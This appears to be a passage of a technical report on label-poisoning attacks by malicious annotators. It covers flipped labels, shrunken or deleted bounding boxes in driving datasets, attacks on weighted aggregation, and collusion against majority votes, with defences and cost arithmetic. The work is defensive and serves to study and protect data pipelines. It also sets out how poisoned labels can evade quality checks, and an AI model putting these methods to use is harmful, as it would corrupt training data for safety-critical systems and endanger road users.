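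Adversarial training exposes the model to an attack while it learns. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) presents a method of this kind called FLORAL. In each round, a simulated attacker ranks the training examples by their influence on the boundary between two classes and flips the labels of a random selection of the most influential ones. The model then takes a training step on the altered labels. FLORAL is built around a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that makes this ranking easy to obtain, but it can be combined with neural networks. On film reviews, FLORAL kept higher accuracy than an ordinary fine-tuned language model as the number of poisoned labels grew.

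The simulated attacker targets influential examples anywhere in the data, and the published attacks that Bal and colleagues also tested are all designed to raise the overall error. FLORAL is therefore a defence against an attacker who wants to make the model worse in general. Someone who flips the label of every stop sign with a sticker on it has a different aim, and FLORAL's success on film reviews is weak evidence that it would stop them.

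If every label in a group is wrong in the same way, no training method can distinguish those labels from correct ones by itself, because nothing in the group's labels contradicts the error. Jagielski and colleagues prove a related result for learners that decide group by group. They suggest using a varied, carefully annotated validation set, but whoever assembles it has to know which groups an attacker might choose.

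## Edits to bounding boxes

Besides flipping class labels, annotators can delete, shift, shrink, or enlarge a box, add one where there is no object, or draw a single box around two objects.

An edit's effect on a detector depends on how the detector is trained. For every image, the detector scores thousands of candidate boxes of different sizes and positions, and the training program compares each candidate with the annotators' boxes by IoU. A candidate that overlaps an annotated box well enough becomes a positive example, and the detector learns to give it the annotated box's class and move its edges to match. Candidates that overlap no annotated box become examples of background.

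| Edit | What the detector learns if annotators make the edit consistently |
|---|---|
| Delete | Objects like this are background |
| Add | This kind of background is an object |
| Shift | The object is further to one side than it really is |
| Shrink | The object is smaller, and so seems further away |
| Enlarge | The object is bigger, and so seems nearer |
| Merge two objects | Two neighbours are one wide object |

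An edit is harder to notice if honest annotators often make the same mistake. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabeled four well-known datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes, which both show street scenes filmed from a car. In the images they checked by hand, the original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. Part of the KITTI figure comes from regions that the dataset leaves unlabeled on purpose, and many of the missed objects are small or half hidden. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the new annotators largely agreed on, errors were much rarer:

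| Error, as a share of the original boxes | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Misplaced box | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 1.2% | 0.1% |

A malicious annotator who deletes the box around a distant pedestrian produces the same error that honest annotators make most often. Deleting the box around a pedestrian directly in front of the car is easier to notice, but still less noticeable than a wrong class label.

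The relabeling by Penquitt and colleagues also shows that boxes can get much less protection than classes. At least 11 annotators judged the class of each object, but only two worked on its box. Someone who moved an edge would therefore have had only one other annotator to outvote, compared with at least ten for someone who lied about a class. Deletion was harder because, in three rounds, annotators saw the objects that others had already marked and added any that were missing, so one person could not hide an object just by skipping it.

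### Why a missing box counts as background

Detector training treats everything outside the annotators' boxes as background, because the boxes are supposed to cover every object. If an annotator deletes a pedestrian's box, every candidate region on that pedestrian becomes a negative example for the pedestrian class. In image classification, by contrast, an image without a label drops out of training.

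A common training technique makes this worse. Background candidates vastly outnumber objects, so many training programs use only the "hard negatives", the background candidates that the detector scores most highly as objects. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (Chadwick and Newman, 2019) describes a detector that trains on three hard negatives for every positive example. The better a detector has learned to recognise pedestrians, the higher it scores an unlabeled one, and the more likely the training program is to use that pedestrian as a hard negative, which trains the detector to treat it as background.

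*Universal Noise Annotation* (Ryoo, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, with a modified version that concentrates on hard examples. On correct COCO labels, the modified version scored slightly higher, 37.7 against 37.4. After the researchers corrupted the labels with 20% each of four kinds of error, including missing boxes, the modified version scored lower, 25.3 against 26.6.

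Deleting boxes at random mostly lowers a detector's confidence, and the detector can still find objects. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) deleted 30% of the boxes in PASCAL VOC. The detector still ranked objects above background about as well as before, but gave them lower scores. A requester who kept the old confidence threshold would lose many detections, but could recover most of them by lowering it.

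Deleting boxes in a pattern does more lasting damage. In *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3*, Koksal, Ince and Alatan (2020) trained a detector on thermal videos of drones after deleting boxes from either randomly chosen frames or unbroken runs of frames, such as the last 25 of every 100. The table shows the share of drones the detector found, first at the usual threshold and then at a threshold adjusted to give 2.4 false alarms a minute, the rate with the original labels.

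| Deleted boxes | Found, usual threshold | Found, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 25%, random frames | 94.1% | 97.2% |
| 25%, consecutive frames | 83.2% | 90.8% |
| 50%, consecutive frames | 34.7% | 56.0% |

With the same number of deletions, random gaps barely reduced performance after the adjustment, while consecutive gaps reduced it by nearly seven percentage points. Koksal and colleagues explain that a run of missing frames removes whole poses of the drone from the training data. After a random deletion, the frames just before and after usually still show the drone in nearly the same position with a correct box. A malicious annotator who deleted the boxes around every pedestrian with a pram would likewise leave no correct examples of them, although a drone against the sky is a much simpler target than a pedestrian on a street.

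An attacker who overdoes this risks discovery. In *AutoDetect*, a study of attacks on military detectors, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) argue that testing would expose a detector that fails completely on one class. As with flipped classes, testing exposes the failure only if the test labels are correct. If the test set also lacks boxes for pedestrians with prams, a detector that finds these people is penalized for false alarms.

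### What random errors cost

Most experiments on faulty boxes change the boxes at random and measure the loss in average precision. To compute this score, a program sorts the detections by confidence and counts a detection as correct if its IoU with a labeled box is high enough. It then summarises how precise the detections remain as the detector finds more of the objects. The required IoU is often 0.5, while COCO's main score averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

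The table combines Chadwick and Newman's results for cars in KITTI, Ryoo and colleagues' results for COCO, and two results from Michielsen's *Every human makes mistakes* (2024). Michielsen used PASCAL VOC and VisDrone, which consists of aerial pictures full of small objects. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Data (score with original labels) | Random edit | Share altered | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
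| KITTI, cars (62.9) | Delete | 25% / 50% | 3.6 / 11.1 |
| KITTI, cars | Shift and resize | 25% / 50% | 5.2 / 12.7 |
| KITTI, cars | Add one box | 25% / 50% of images | 6.9 / 4.2 |
| KITTI, cars | All three | 25% / 50% | 17.2 / 31.2 |
| COCO (37.4) | Delete | 10% / 20% | 0.6 / 1.3 |
| COCO | Misplace | 10% / 20% | 0.8 / 2.0 |
| COCO | Add | 10% / 20% | 0.5 / 0.9 |
| PASCAL VOC (54.1) | Delete | 30% / 50% | 2.2 / 7.9 |
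| VisDrone (24.6) | Delete | 50% | 7.2 |

Deleting half the boxes in KITTI lowers the score by only 11 points, a small effect for an attacker who would need to control half the labeling. The VisDrone loss is nearly a third of the original score, which Michielsen attributes to the many small objects, which are harder to learn. Differences of a few points in the KITTI results may be due to chance, since adding boxes to half the images did less harm than adding them to a quarter.

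Random extra boxes do especially little damage to a detector. *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (2022) added about as many false boxes to a set of aerial photographs as it had real ones, and average precision fell from 94.2 to 94.0. Random boxes cover bits of field, road and roof that have nothing in common, so the detector has no false object to learn, as it would if annotators boxed every manhole cover as a pedestrian. Koksal and colleagues tried to create such a pattern by tracking false boxes from frame to frame, but these did slightly less damage than random ones. They concluded that their method had failed to produce false objects that the detector could generalise from, so it remains an open question whether consistent false boxes would do more damage.

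Different kinds of error can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Ryoo and colleagues tested four kinds on COCO. When they introduced each separately at 20%, the losses added up to less than 7 points, but when they introduced all four together, the loss was 10.8 points. At 5%, the combined loss was about the same as the sum.

Researchers disagree on whether bad boxes are worse than bad class labels. *FMG-Det* (2025) cites earlier work in which box errors did much more harm. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) reports a comparable effect on KITTI. Ryoo and colleagues found wrong classes slightly more harmful, at 2.4 points against 2.0. The disagreement is partly about what to count as a bad box. A figure such as "20% of boxes altered" leaves out how far the boxes moved, which varies greatly between experiments.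 The strongest setting in *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations* (2020) moves each edge by up to 40% of the box's width or height. One setting illustrated in *FMG-Det* moves the box almost completely off the object. A careful attacker would not make edits that crude, because comparing the box with another annotator's would reveal them.

### Edits that all point one way

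Averaging reduces random errors in box size, but not errors that all go in the same direction. If the heights of 400 pedestrian boxes are each wrong by typically 10%, and the errors are independent and equally likely to be too large or too small, the average height is off by only about 10% / √400 = 0.5%. If all 400 boxes are 15% too short, the average is also 15% too short, and collecting more boxes from the same annotators does not help.

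The same applies inside the detector. When similar pedestrians have boxes of different heights, training settles on a value in between. A penalty on the squared error favours the mean, so if a fifth of the boxes are 15% too short, the detector's boxes come out about 3% too short. A penalty on the absolute error favours the median, which a minority of short boxes hardly moves. (Real detectors see more than one kind of pedestrian and often use other penalties, so this is a guide to the direction of the effect and not a forecast.)

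Chadwick and Newman adapted co-teaching, a method for coping with random errors. It trains two networks side by side, and each learns only from the examples that fit the other's predictions well. Their version judges each object separately, where the original accepts or rejects a whole image, so the networks can still learn from the good boxes in an image that also contains a bad one. With all three kinds of box error at 50%, it raised average precision on KITTI from 31.7 to 60.5, close to the 62.9 of a detector trained on the original labels. But like the methods for class labels, co-teaching relies on the wrong labels not forming a dominant pattern of their own.

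There is little direct evidence on what one-way errors do in training. The closest experiment comes from medicine. *Label noise in segmentation networks* (2021) trained networks to mark tumours pixel by pixel after cropping half of each tumour out of the training labels. One version always removed the left half. Consistently removing half of each tumour lowered performance by only 5% to 8%, which surprised the researchers. This result may not carry over to boxes. The left half of a tumour looks much like the right half, so the network can still recognise it. But if every box starts at a pedestrian's chin instead of the top of the head, nothing in the data shows where the edge should be.

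*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* reports that correcting laser-scan test boxes misplaced in one direction changed benchmark scores by more than a new detection method typically improves on the previous one. An attacker who moved test boxes in one direction could therefore make the worse of two detectors look better.

*Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) proposes a correction for honest annotators' errors. Assuming that tired people misplace boxes by a typical amount, it shifts every box by a single average for the whole dataset. A similar correction might undo a malicious bias that affects all boxes. But if the attacker shrinks only pedestrian boxes, and those are 2% of the total, the average hardly changes and the correction leaves them almost as they were.

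### How much error a tolerance lets through

A camera that sees a person of known height can estimate how far away they are, which makes it possible to express a requester's IoU tolerance in metres. If f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H the person's real height and h the height of the box in pixels, the distance is

d = f × H / h.

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall whose box is 85 pixels high is 1,000 × 1.7 / 85 = 20 metres away. If an annotator cuts 15% off the box's height and leaves the width alone, the new box lies entirely inside the old one and has 85% of its area, so the IoU is 0.85. A requester who accepts anything above 0.7 would accept this box. But its height is now 72.25 pixels, which implies a distance of 23.5 metres. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers the extra 3.5 metres in a quarter of a second.

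If an edit only cuts the box's height, the implied distance is the true distance divided by the IoU. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, an annotator could make a pedestrian at 20 metres appear to be almost 28.6 metres away. Shrinking the width in proportion uses up some of the tolerance and lowers the limit to 23.9 metres. Enlarging only the height can make the pedestrian appear as close as 14 metres.

Such a detector would lose little average precision. If it drew every pedestrian's box 15% too short but was otherwise perfect, it would lose nothing at an IoU threshold of 0.5, even when scored against correct test labels. It would fail only the two strictest of the ten thresholds in COCO's main score. Automatic searches for bad labels also have more trouble finding misplaced boxes than wrong classes, according to *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026).

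A tolerance in pixels can be much stricter than an IoU threshold. Chan, Li and colleagues (2024) relabeled part of KITTI in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, under a rule that a box must contain all visible parts of a vehicle with an error of at most 3 pixels. The better labels raised detector scores by up to 9%. For our pedestrian, the rule would allow 3 missing pixels at the top and 3 at the bottom, which would leave a box 79 pixels high and an estimated distance of 21.5 metres. For height alone, the rule is stricter than an IoU threshold of 0.7 for any box more than 20 pixels high. A person 20 pixels high is 85 metres away, so the rule's looser tolerance beyond that distance matters less.

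How much these edits affect a car depends on whether it estimates distance from box size. Many cars also carry radar or laser scanners, but cheaper systems may have only a camera. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) tested a small network that estimates distance from the dimensions of a detector's boxes. When the detector drew shrunken boxes around cars in KITTI, the average distance error rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. An annotator could not carry out this attack, because the detector shrinks a box only when a particular patch appears on the car in the picture. But the experiment confirms that slightly undersized boxes can cause distance errors of several metres.

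### Merging several annotators' boxes

When several annotators label the same image, the requester has to merge their boxes into one set. Software first matches boxes that refer to the same object, usually by grouping those from different annotators whose IoU exceeds a threshold. It then combines each group edge by edge, taking the mean, median or weighted mean of the positions. Boxes that match no others go to a vote on whether the object exists.

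The matching step limits what an attacker can do. A box that is far too small matches nothing, so it doesn't affect the size of the merged box. A box drawn around two people also fails to match. If they are equally large and stand side by side without a gap, the wide box has an IoU of only 0.5 with each person's own box, so at a threshold of 0.7 it joins neither group. In effect, the annotator has voted for a nonexistent object and against both people.

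An edit that stays within the threshold does get through to the merging step. Here is the 20-metre pedestrian again, with three annotators and one or two of them cutting the height by 15%:

| Annotators who cut the height | Distance from mean height | Distance from median height |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 20.0 m | 20.0 m |
| One of three | 21.1 m | 20.0 m |
| Two of three | 22.2 m | 23.5 m |

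A single malicious annotator has no effect on the median, but two move it all the way to the false height. Every annotator influences the mean, so it is worse than the median against one attacker and better against two. The median is safer if attackers are few and at least three annotators label each object.

### Weighted means and an attack on them

A weighted mean is meant to improve on the plain mean by giving reliable annotators more influence. One widely used way to set the weights is CRH, short for "conflict resolution on heterogeneous data". Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, explain how it works before they attack it. CRH starts with equal weights and alternates between two steps. In the first, it estimates the value of each item i as the weighted mean of the answers:

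xᵢ = Σ wᵤ xᵢᵤ / Σ wᵤ,

where xᵢᵤ is the answer of annotator u and wᵤ that annotator's weight. In the second, it adds up the squared differences between each annotator's answers and the current estimates. If Dᵤ is this sum for annotator u and D is the total for all annotators, the new weight is

wᵤ = log(D / Dᵤ).

Annotators whose labels are close to the estimates are given more weight, which pulls the next round's estimates closer to their labels. The two steps repeat until the estimates and weights converge.

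Suppose three annotators draw the same set of boxes, with squared differences that sum to 400, 400 and 200. Their weights are log(1,000/400) = 0.92 for each of the first two and log(1,000/200) = 1.61 for the third, who therefore has 47% of the total. If the third annotator cuts our pedestrian's height by 15%, the weighted mean puts the person 21.5 metres away, compared with 21.1 for the plain mean. When the other two have equal sums, the third annotator outweighs both of them together once the third's sum is below about 41% of each of theirs. A weighted median would then equal the third annotator's value. Drawing ordinary boxes carefully therefore helps a malicious annotator avoid suspicion and gain weight in CRH.

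Fang and colleagues tested how far an attacker could exploit this. In one of their datasets, 38 workers had scored 700 short texts for emotion on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten workers per text. The team added malicious workers until they made up 10% of the pool, which by their formula means four people, and chose 60 texts as targets. An optimisation program used every honest answer and the aggregation method to pick the false scores, and kept each one between the lowest and highest honest scores so that it would not stand out. On target texts where the attack had little chance of success, the malicious workers answered much like the honest majority, which increased their weight on the other targets.

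Fang and colleagues report that this attack by four people raised the "average estimation error" to 93.69. They measure error as the squared difference between the estimates before and after the attack, so the scores typically moved by the square root of that figure, 9.7 points, or about 5% of the 200-point scale. This is a lot for one malicious answer against ten honest ones, because with equal weights the malicious answer would have to be more than 100 points away from the honest average to have that effect. Random false answers did much less damage. In a test on the same data with 20% malicious workers, CRH gave the attackers higher weights than the honest workers.

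Fang and colleagues propose two defences. The first, the median of weighted averages, sorts the answers to each item by size, divides them into groups, and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. Extreme answers end up in the outer groups, where they don't affect the median. The second defence removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. It performed better in the tests, but the comparison is unfair because the requester must already know that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious.

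Both defences reduced the damage, but less so as the malicious share grew. On a set of temperature forecasts with 30% malicious workers, the median of weighted averages still had a squared error of 14.57, which corresponds to about 3.8 degrees. With only three annotators per box, dividing the answers into three groups leaves one answer in each, so the median of weighted averages becomes the ordinary median.

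These results come from data other than boxes, so applying them to boxes is an inference. The same arithmetic applies because the edge of a box is a number, like a score, but honest annotators disagree by very different amounts. People can differ by a hundred points on how surprised a text sounds, so an attacker can move the score a long way while staying within the honest range. Careful annotators should differ by only a few pixels on a pedestrian in plain view, so the same attack could hardly move the box. However, an attacker has no reason to stay within a few pixels if the requester accepts any box with an IoU above 0.7.

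## Redundancy and majority voting

A majority vote can protect a class label from one dishonest annotator, just as a median can protect the size of a box. If one of three annotators labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the final label is still "stop sign". *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) describes this rule as widely used. It works well against honest mistakes, but its strength against annotators who have agreed on a wrong answer depends heavily on how the requester assigns items to annotators.

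### Independent errors

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose each annotator is wrong with probability q, whatever the others answer. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two annotators err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

P₃ = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

If q = 10%, P₃ is 2.8%. With five annotators, at least three must err:

P₅ = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵ = 10q³ − 15q⁴ + 6q⁵,

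which is 0.9%. An even number of votes can end in a tie. If the requester breaks ties with a coin toss, two votes give an error rate of q² + ½ × 2q(1 − q) = q, so the second annotator adds nothing.

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) prove in *Minority Reports* that adding two votes to a majority vote lowers the error rate when q, the probability that an annotator errs, is below one half, and raises it when q is above one half. Their result on long-run error rates implies that, once there are many votes, each extra pair multiplies the error rate by about 4q(1 − q). That factor is 0.36 when annotators err 10% of the time, but 0.96 when they err 40% of the time.

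Real crowds partly follow this pattern. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues) tested several ways of combining answers on 1,000 yes-or-no items. Accuracy rose by around 20 points as the number of answers per item went from one to ten, and barely rose after that. In another dataset, where workers chose among several labels, extra answers stopped helping after about five, and majority voting got only 36% of the items right. More votes cannot correct an item that most of the crowd gets wrong. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) found that majority voting outperformed most of the more elaborate methods when each item had at least five answers and workers were mostly reliable.

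### Coordinated errors

Suppose honest annotators never err, but a malicious group has agreed on a wrong answer for each target item. If the pool is large and the requester assigns items at random, each vote on a target item is wrong with probability f, the malicious share of the pool. The same formulas apply with f in place of q. The table shows the share of target items that the group wins.

| Malicious share f | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 11 votes |
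|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% | 7.8% |

In the earlier example of 400 wheelchair users among 20,000 images, an attacker with 10% of the pool could get about 11 of the 400 mislabeled as "cyclists" with three votes per image, and three or four with five votes. That is too few to affect a model much. The attacker would need half of the pool to get half of the group mislabeled this way.

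Honest errors help the attacker if they match the attacker's answer. If honest annotators give that answer with probability e, the chance that a single vote is wrong becomes

q = f + (1 − f)e.

With f = 10% and e = 10%, q is 19%, and three votes fail 9.5% of the time, against 2.8% with no attacker at all. Five votes fail 5.1% of the time instead of 0.9%. Extra votes start to favour the attacker once q exceeds one half, which happens when

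f > (1 − 2e) / (2 − 2e).

If honest annotators never get an item wrong, malicious annotators must make up about 50% of the pool to swing a majority vote. That threshold falls to 44% if honest annotators err 10% of the time, and to 17% if they err 40% of the time, as they could on a distant wheelchair half hidden by a parked car. In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) studied 2,700 questions from Microsoft's in-house crowdsourcing platform, each with at least 50 answers. The gap between the two most common answers was spread almost evenly over a wide range, so close votes were not rare.

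With more than two classes, honest errors spread over several wrong answers, so they usually help the attacker less. But the most common answer may then win with less than half of the votes. For example, two colluders who both say "cyclist" beat three honest annotators who give three different answers. If three annotators all disagree, one option in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) is to pick one of their answers at random, which gives a lone malicious annotator a one-in-three chance of having their label chosen.

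### Small teams

In a small team, each malicious annotator assigned to an item leaves fewer for the remaining places. If m of N annotators are malicious, the probability that exactly j of them are among the k who label an item is

C(m, j) × C(N − m, k − j) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. This is the hypergeometric formula. For two colluders in a team of 20 and three votes, the chance that both get the item is 1 × 18 / 1,140 = 1.6%. The large-pool formula would give 2.8% for the same 10% share. With five votes, two colluders can never win against honest annotators who make no mistakes.

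High redundancy in a small team is therefore strong protection. Liao and colleagues asked a team of 18 annotators a question about 16,000 objects in driving images, and nearly always collected 11 votes per object. If honest annotators never erred, at least six of the 18 would have to collude to outvote them on any object, and those six would succeed on only 2.5% of objects. But people in a small team may know one another, so a third of the team could be easier to recruit than a third of an anonymous crowd.

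### When workers choose their tasks

These figures all assume random assignment. In a pool of 1,000 annotators, two colluding accounts would both be assigned the same three-vote item about once in every 166,500 items. If annotators choose their own work, the two accounts can both take the same item, and their two votes will always decide its label.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (*Closure FAQs*, 2026), let workers choose their tasks. Workers who had picked a job received similar items one after another, according to the site's *FAQs*. They could return an item without affecting their rating, so they also had some choice within a job. The site limited how many items a worker could do per day, which matters because labeling can be very fast. In one of Liao and colleagues' datasets, annotators took 0.9 seconds on average to answer a question. At that speed,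 two accounts could each label 20,000 images in five hours, if other workers did not fill the places first.

Even when a platform assigns items at random, colluders can gain influence by working at the same time. Liao and colleagues' annotators received random items but chose their own hours. The larger of their two datasets had 94 annotators. If four annotators in a pool of that size colluded, and each item received three votes, random assignment across the whole pool would let them outvote the honest annotators on 0.4% of their targets. If all four worked in a quiet hour with only 16 others online, that figure would rise to 8.8% of the targets labeled in that hour. The relevant malicious share is the share among people who could receive the item, so a requester who counts all registered accounts will underestimate it.

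Annotators also contribute unequally. Zheng and colleagues found that most workers answered only a few items, while a few workers answered very many. If 50 malicious annotators in a pool of 1,000 each do four times as much work as the others, they cast 17% of the votes. With three votes per item, their success rate rises from 0.7% to about 8%.

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, reduce the influence of prolific workers by dividing each vote by the estimated probability that the worker would answer that item. With two answers per item, this raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.9% on one set of text questions where prolific workers tended to be less accurate. They also report that this weighting makes voting more robust to colluding workers. However, an attacker who spread the same votes over many rarely used accounts would gain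 weight under this rule.

*Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses from the Crowd* (2014) suggests that a requester can also dilute a group of colluders by enlarging the pool of annotators. With three votes per item, ten colluders hold the majority on 2.6% of the items they target in a pool of 100, but on only 0.03% in a pool of 1,000. This works only if the group stays the same size, and on a platform anyone can join, the number of duplicate accounts can grow with the pool.

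### Hidden answers and independent judgment

*Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) recommends random assignment, possibly with shuffled worker and task numbers, to prevent workers from colluding on some tasks and not others. Shuffled numbers make it harder for two annotators to compare lists, but annotators can still coordinate based on what they recognise in the images. For example, a group can agree once to label every wheelchair user a cyclist and follow that rule without communicating again.

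Such a group can therefore still win votes when the other annotators' answers are hidden, but it has to leave evidence, because a malicious annotator cannot tell whether an accomplice has the same item. The table shows the outcomes for three votes and f = 10%, assuming that malicious annotators lie about every target item they receive and honest ones never err.

| Malicious votes | Share of target items | Final label | Visible disagreement |
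|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | Right | None |
| One | 24.3% | Right | A malicious annotator is outvoted |
| Two | 2.7% | Wrong | An honest annotator is outvoted |
| Three | 0.1% | Wrong | None |

The group loses nearly nine votes for each one it wins. If its members could find out who else was assigned an item, they could lie only when they were sure to win. They would still win 2.8% of the target items, but every annotator seen disagreeing with the majority would be honest. Those honest annotators can lose work as a result, as *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* warns that duplicate accounts sharing an answer can get good independent workers rejected.

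Some projects rely on instructions to keep answers separate. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset of texts labeled for safety, told annotators not to look at one another's work. Mechanical Turk's rules forbade workers to share answers with each other. Such rules stop honest people from influencing each other, but they don't stop people who intend to cheat.

Honest answers can also lose their independence when annotators use the same AI model. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of the site's workers used AI for their tasks. If 46% of a labeling pool copied one model's answers, at least two of three annotators would be copying on 44% of items, and the model alone would decide those labels. Annotators who copied the model would unknowingly help an attacker who chose targets that the model already got wrong.

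Unlike weighted voting, majority voting counts each annotator's label equally, regardless of their record. Even banning an annotator may not remove their influence. Under Toloka's *restore task overlap* rule, answers a banned worker has already submitted still count unless the requester rejects them manually.

### Stopping early and adding votes

Many items are easy, so collecting a fixed number of votes for each one wastes money. Adaptive schemes collect more answers only where they seem necessary. Appen, a labeling company, gives the example of collecting three to five answers per item. Its *Job Settings Guide to Variable Judgments* explains that the requester can stop when enough answers match or when a confidence score is high enough. Toloka's *DynamicOverlapConfig* similarly adds annotators until confidence reaches a minimum or the number of answers reaches a cap. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing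 with Complex Annotations*, by Meir, Nguyen and colleagues, extends the idea to bounding boxes.

With two possible answers, stopping at two matching votes gives the same final label as always collecting three, because the third vote could not change the result. Likewise, stopping at three matching votes gives the same label as always collecting five. In the table comparing these rules, the cost column assumes that annotators err 5% of the time on ordinary items, and the other columns assume f = 10% and no honest errors on target items.

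| Rule | Average votes per ordinary item | Target items won | Won without any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always three | 3 | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Stop at two matching, at most three | 2.1 | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Always five | 5 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Stop at three matching, at most five | 3.2 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Collecting votes until three match gives the same protection as a majority of five, but takes only slightly more than three votes on average. Stopping at two matching votes takes almost a third fewer votes than always collecting three, but makes a false label ten times as likely to pass without a dissenting vote.

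This difference matters if someone trustworthy reviews the disagreements. The annotation program Potato has a feature called *Heterogeneous Annotator Coverage* that can send items with low agreement to an adjudicator. If the adjudicator always decided correctly, the attacker would win only the unanimous items, which would be 0.1% of targets when the requester always collects three votes and 1.0% when collection stops at two.

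Disagreement is weak evidence of an attack, though, because honest annotators often disagree. If honest annotators err 5% of the time and each image gets three votes, about 14% of the 19,600 images without a wheelchair user, or about 2,800, will have a split vote. The attack adds about 108 split votes among the 400 targets. A reviewer who looked at individual splits would find mostly honest mistakes, and would notice the attack only by seeing that wheelchairs came up unusually often.

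Some adaptive rules can leave one annotator's label unchecked. *Collecting High Quality Overlapping Labels at Low Cost* describes a scheme for search results that requests more labels only if the first judge calls a result relevant, which takes about 1.4 labels per result. A similar rule for street scenes would check reported pedestrians but accept a single annotator's report that there were none.

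Liao and colleagues go further and cancel votes predicted by a statistical model to disagree with the majority. In a simulation on their larger dataset, this removed 35% of the votes, about 92 hours of work, and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. The rule cancels a vote only if there are at least three earlier votes and less than 20% of them dissent. Two colluders and one honest annotator would not meet that condition, but three colluders who answered first would, and the rule might then cancel the votes of the people most likely to contradict them. The simulation measured only agreement with the original majority, not whether that majority was right.

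### The price of more votes

Amazon's labeling service defaults to three annotators for image classes and five for boxes, according to AWS's *Enhanced data labeling* guide. Cost rises in proportion to the number of annotators, so labeling 600 images with three annotators each takes 1,800 paid tasks. For a rough idea of prices, *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) paid 15 workers 6 cents each per abstract, or 90 cents in total. At 6 cents a vote, labeling 20,000 images would cost $3,600 with three votes per image, $6,000 with five and $13,200 with eleven.

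With a malicious share of f = 10%, moving from three votes to five cuts the attacker's success rate from 2.8% to 0.9%. Keeping three votes and halving f to 5% cuts it slightly more, to 0.7%. A requester who can keep out duplicate accounts cheaply should therefore do that before raising k.

### Redundancy in driving datasets

Public driving datasets do not always include the individual votes behind their labels. Liao and colleagues used new labels for parts of EuroCity Persons and the Zenseact Open Dataset because the original annotators' votes were not public. Several driving datasets from 2026 have people work in sequence instead of voting.

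For *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an in-house team drew road maps in stages, and annotators rotated so that no one person handled a region throughout. A later annotator may notice an earlier one's error, but nobody repeats the work independently. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a stricter process, in which one person corrects a machine-written description of an unusual traffic scene and three evaluators must all approve it. If 10% of evaluators were malicious and the honest ones missed nothing, a false description would get three approvals only 0.1% of the time. But any evaluator can block a correct description, and 27% of scenes would have at least one malicious evaluator who could do so. Blocked descriptions go back to the first annotator and then to the panel again, which takes time and gives a malicious first annotator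 another try.

In *nuReasoning* (2026), one expert corrects machine-made labels and a second audits them. The paper states that its agreement figures do not measure agreement between independent annotators. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a set of 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, had one annotator per image. Two of the four annotators, who had each labeled 125 images, then reviewed all 500, so they were partly checking their own work.

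One annotator and one reviewer can be safer than a majority vote among three annotators. Suppose the attacker controls 10% of both annotators and reviewers, and reviewers can reject labels but not change them. If honest reviewers catch every false label, one gets through only when both people are malicious, which happens 1% of the time. If honest reviewers miss a fifth of false labels, the rate is 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 2.8%, the same as for three votes. But if reviewers can change labels and nobody checks the changes, a malicious reviewer can act alone, and the attacker can falsify at least 10% of the target labels.

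## Worker-quality models

A worker-quality model estimates each annotator's reliability and weights their answers accordingly, even if the requester doesn't know the right answer to any item. This usually improves the final labels and removes the influence of annotators who lie about everything, but an annotator who rarely lies can gain more influence than they would have if every vote counted equally.

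### The Dawid-Skene model

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known worker-quality model in 1979. It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer. Each cell holds the probability that the annotator gives that answer when the item belongs to that class. The annotator in this invented example rarely mistakes anything for a wheelchair user, but takes a quarter of wheelchair users for pedestrians:

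| True class | Answers "pedestrian" | Answers "cyclist" | Answers "wheelchair user" |
|---|---|---|---|
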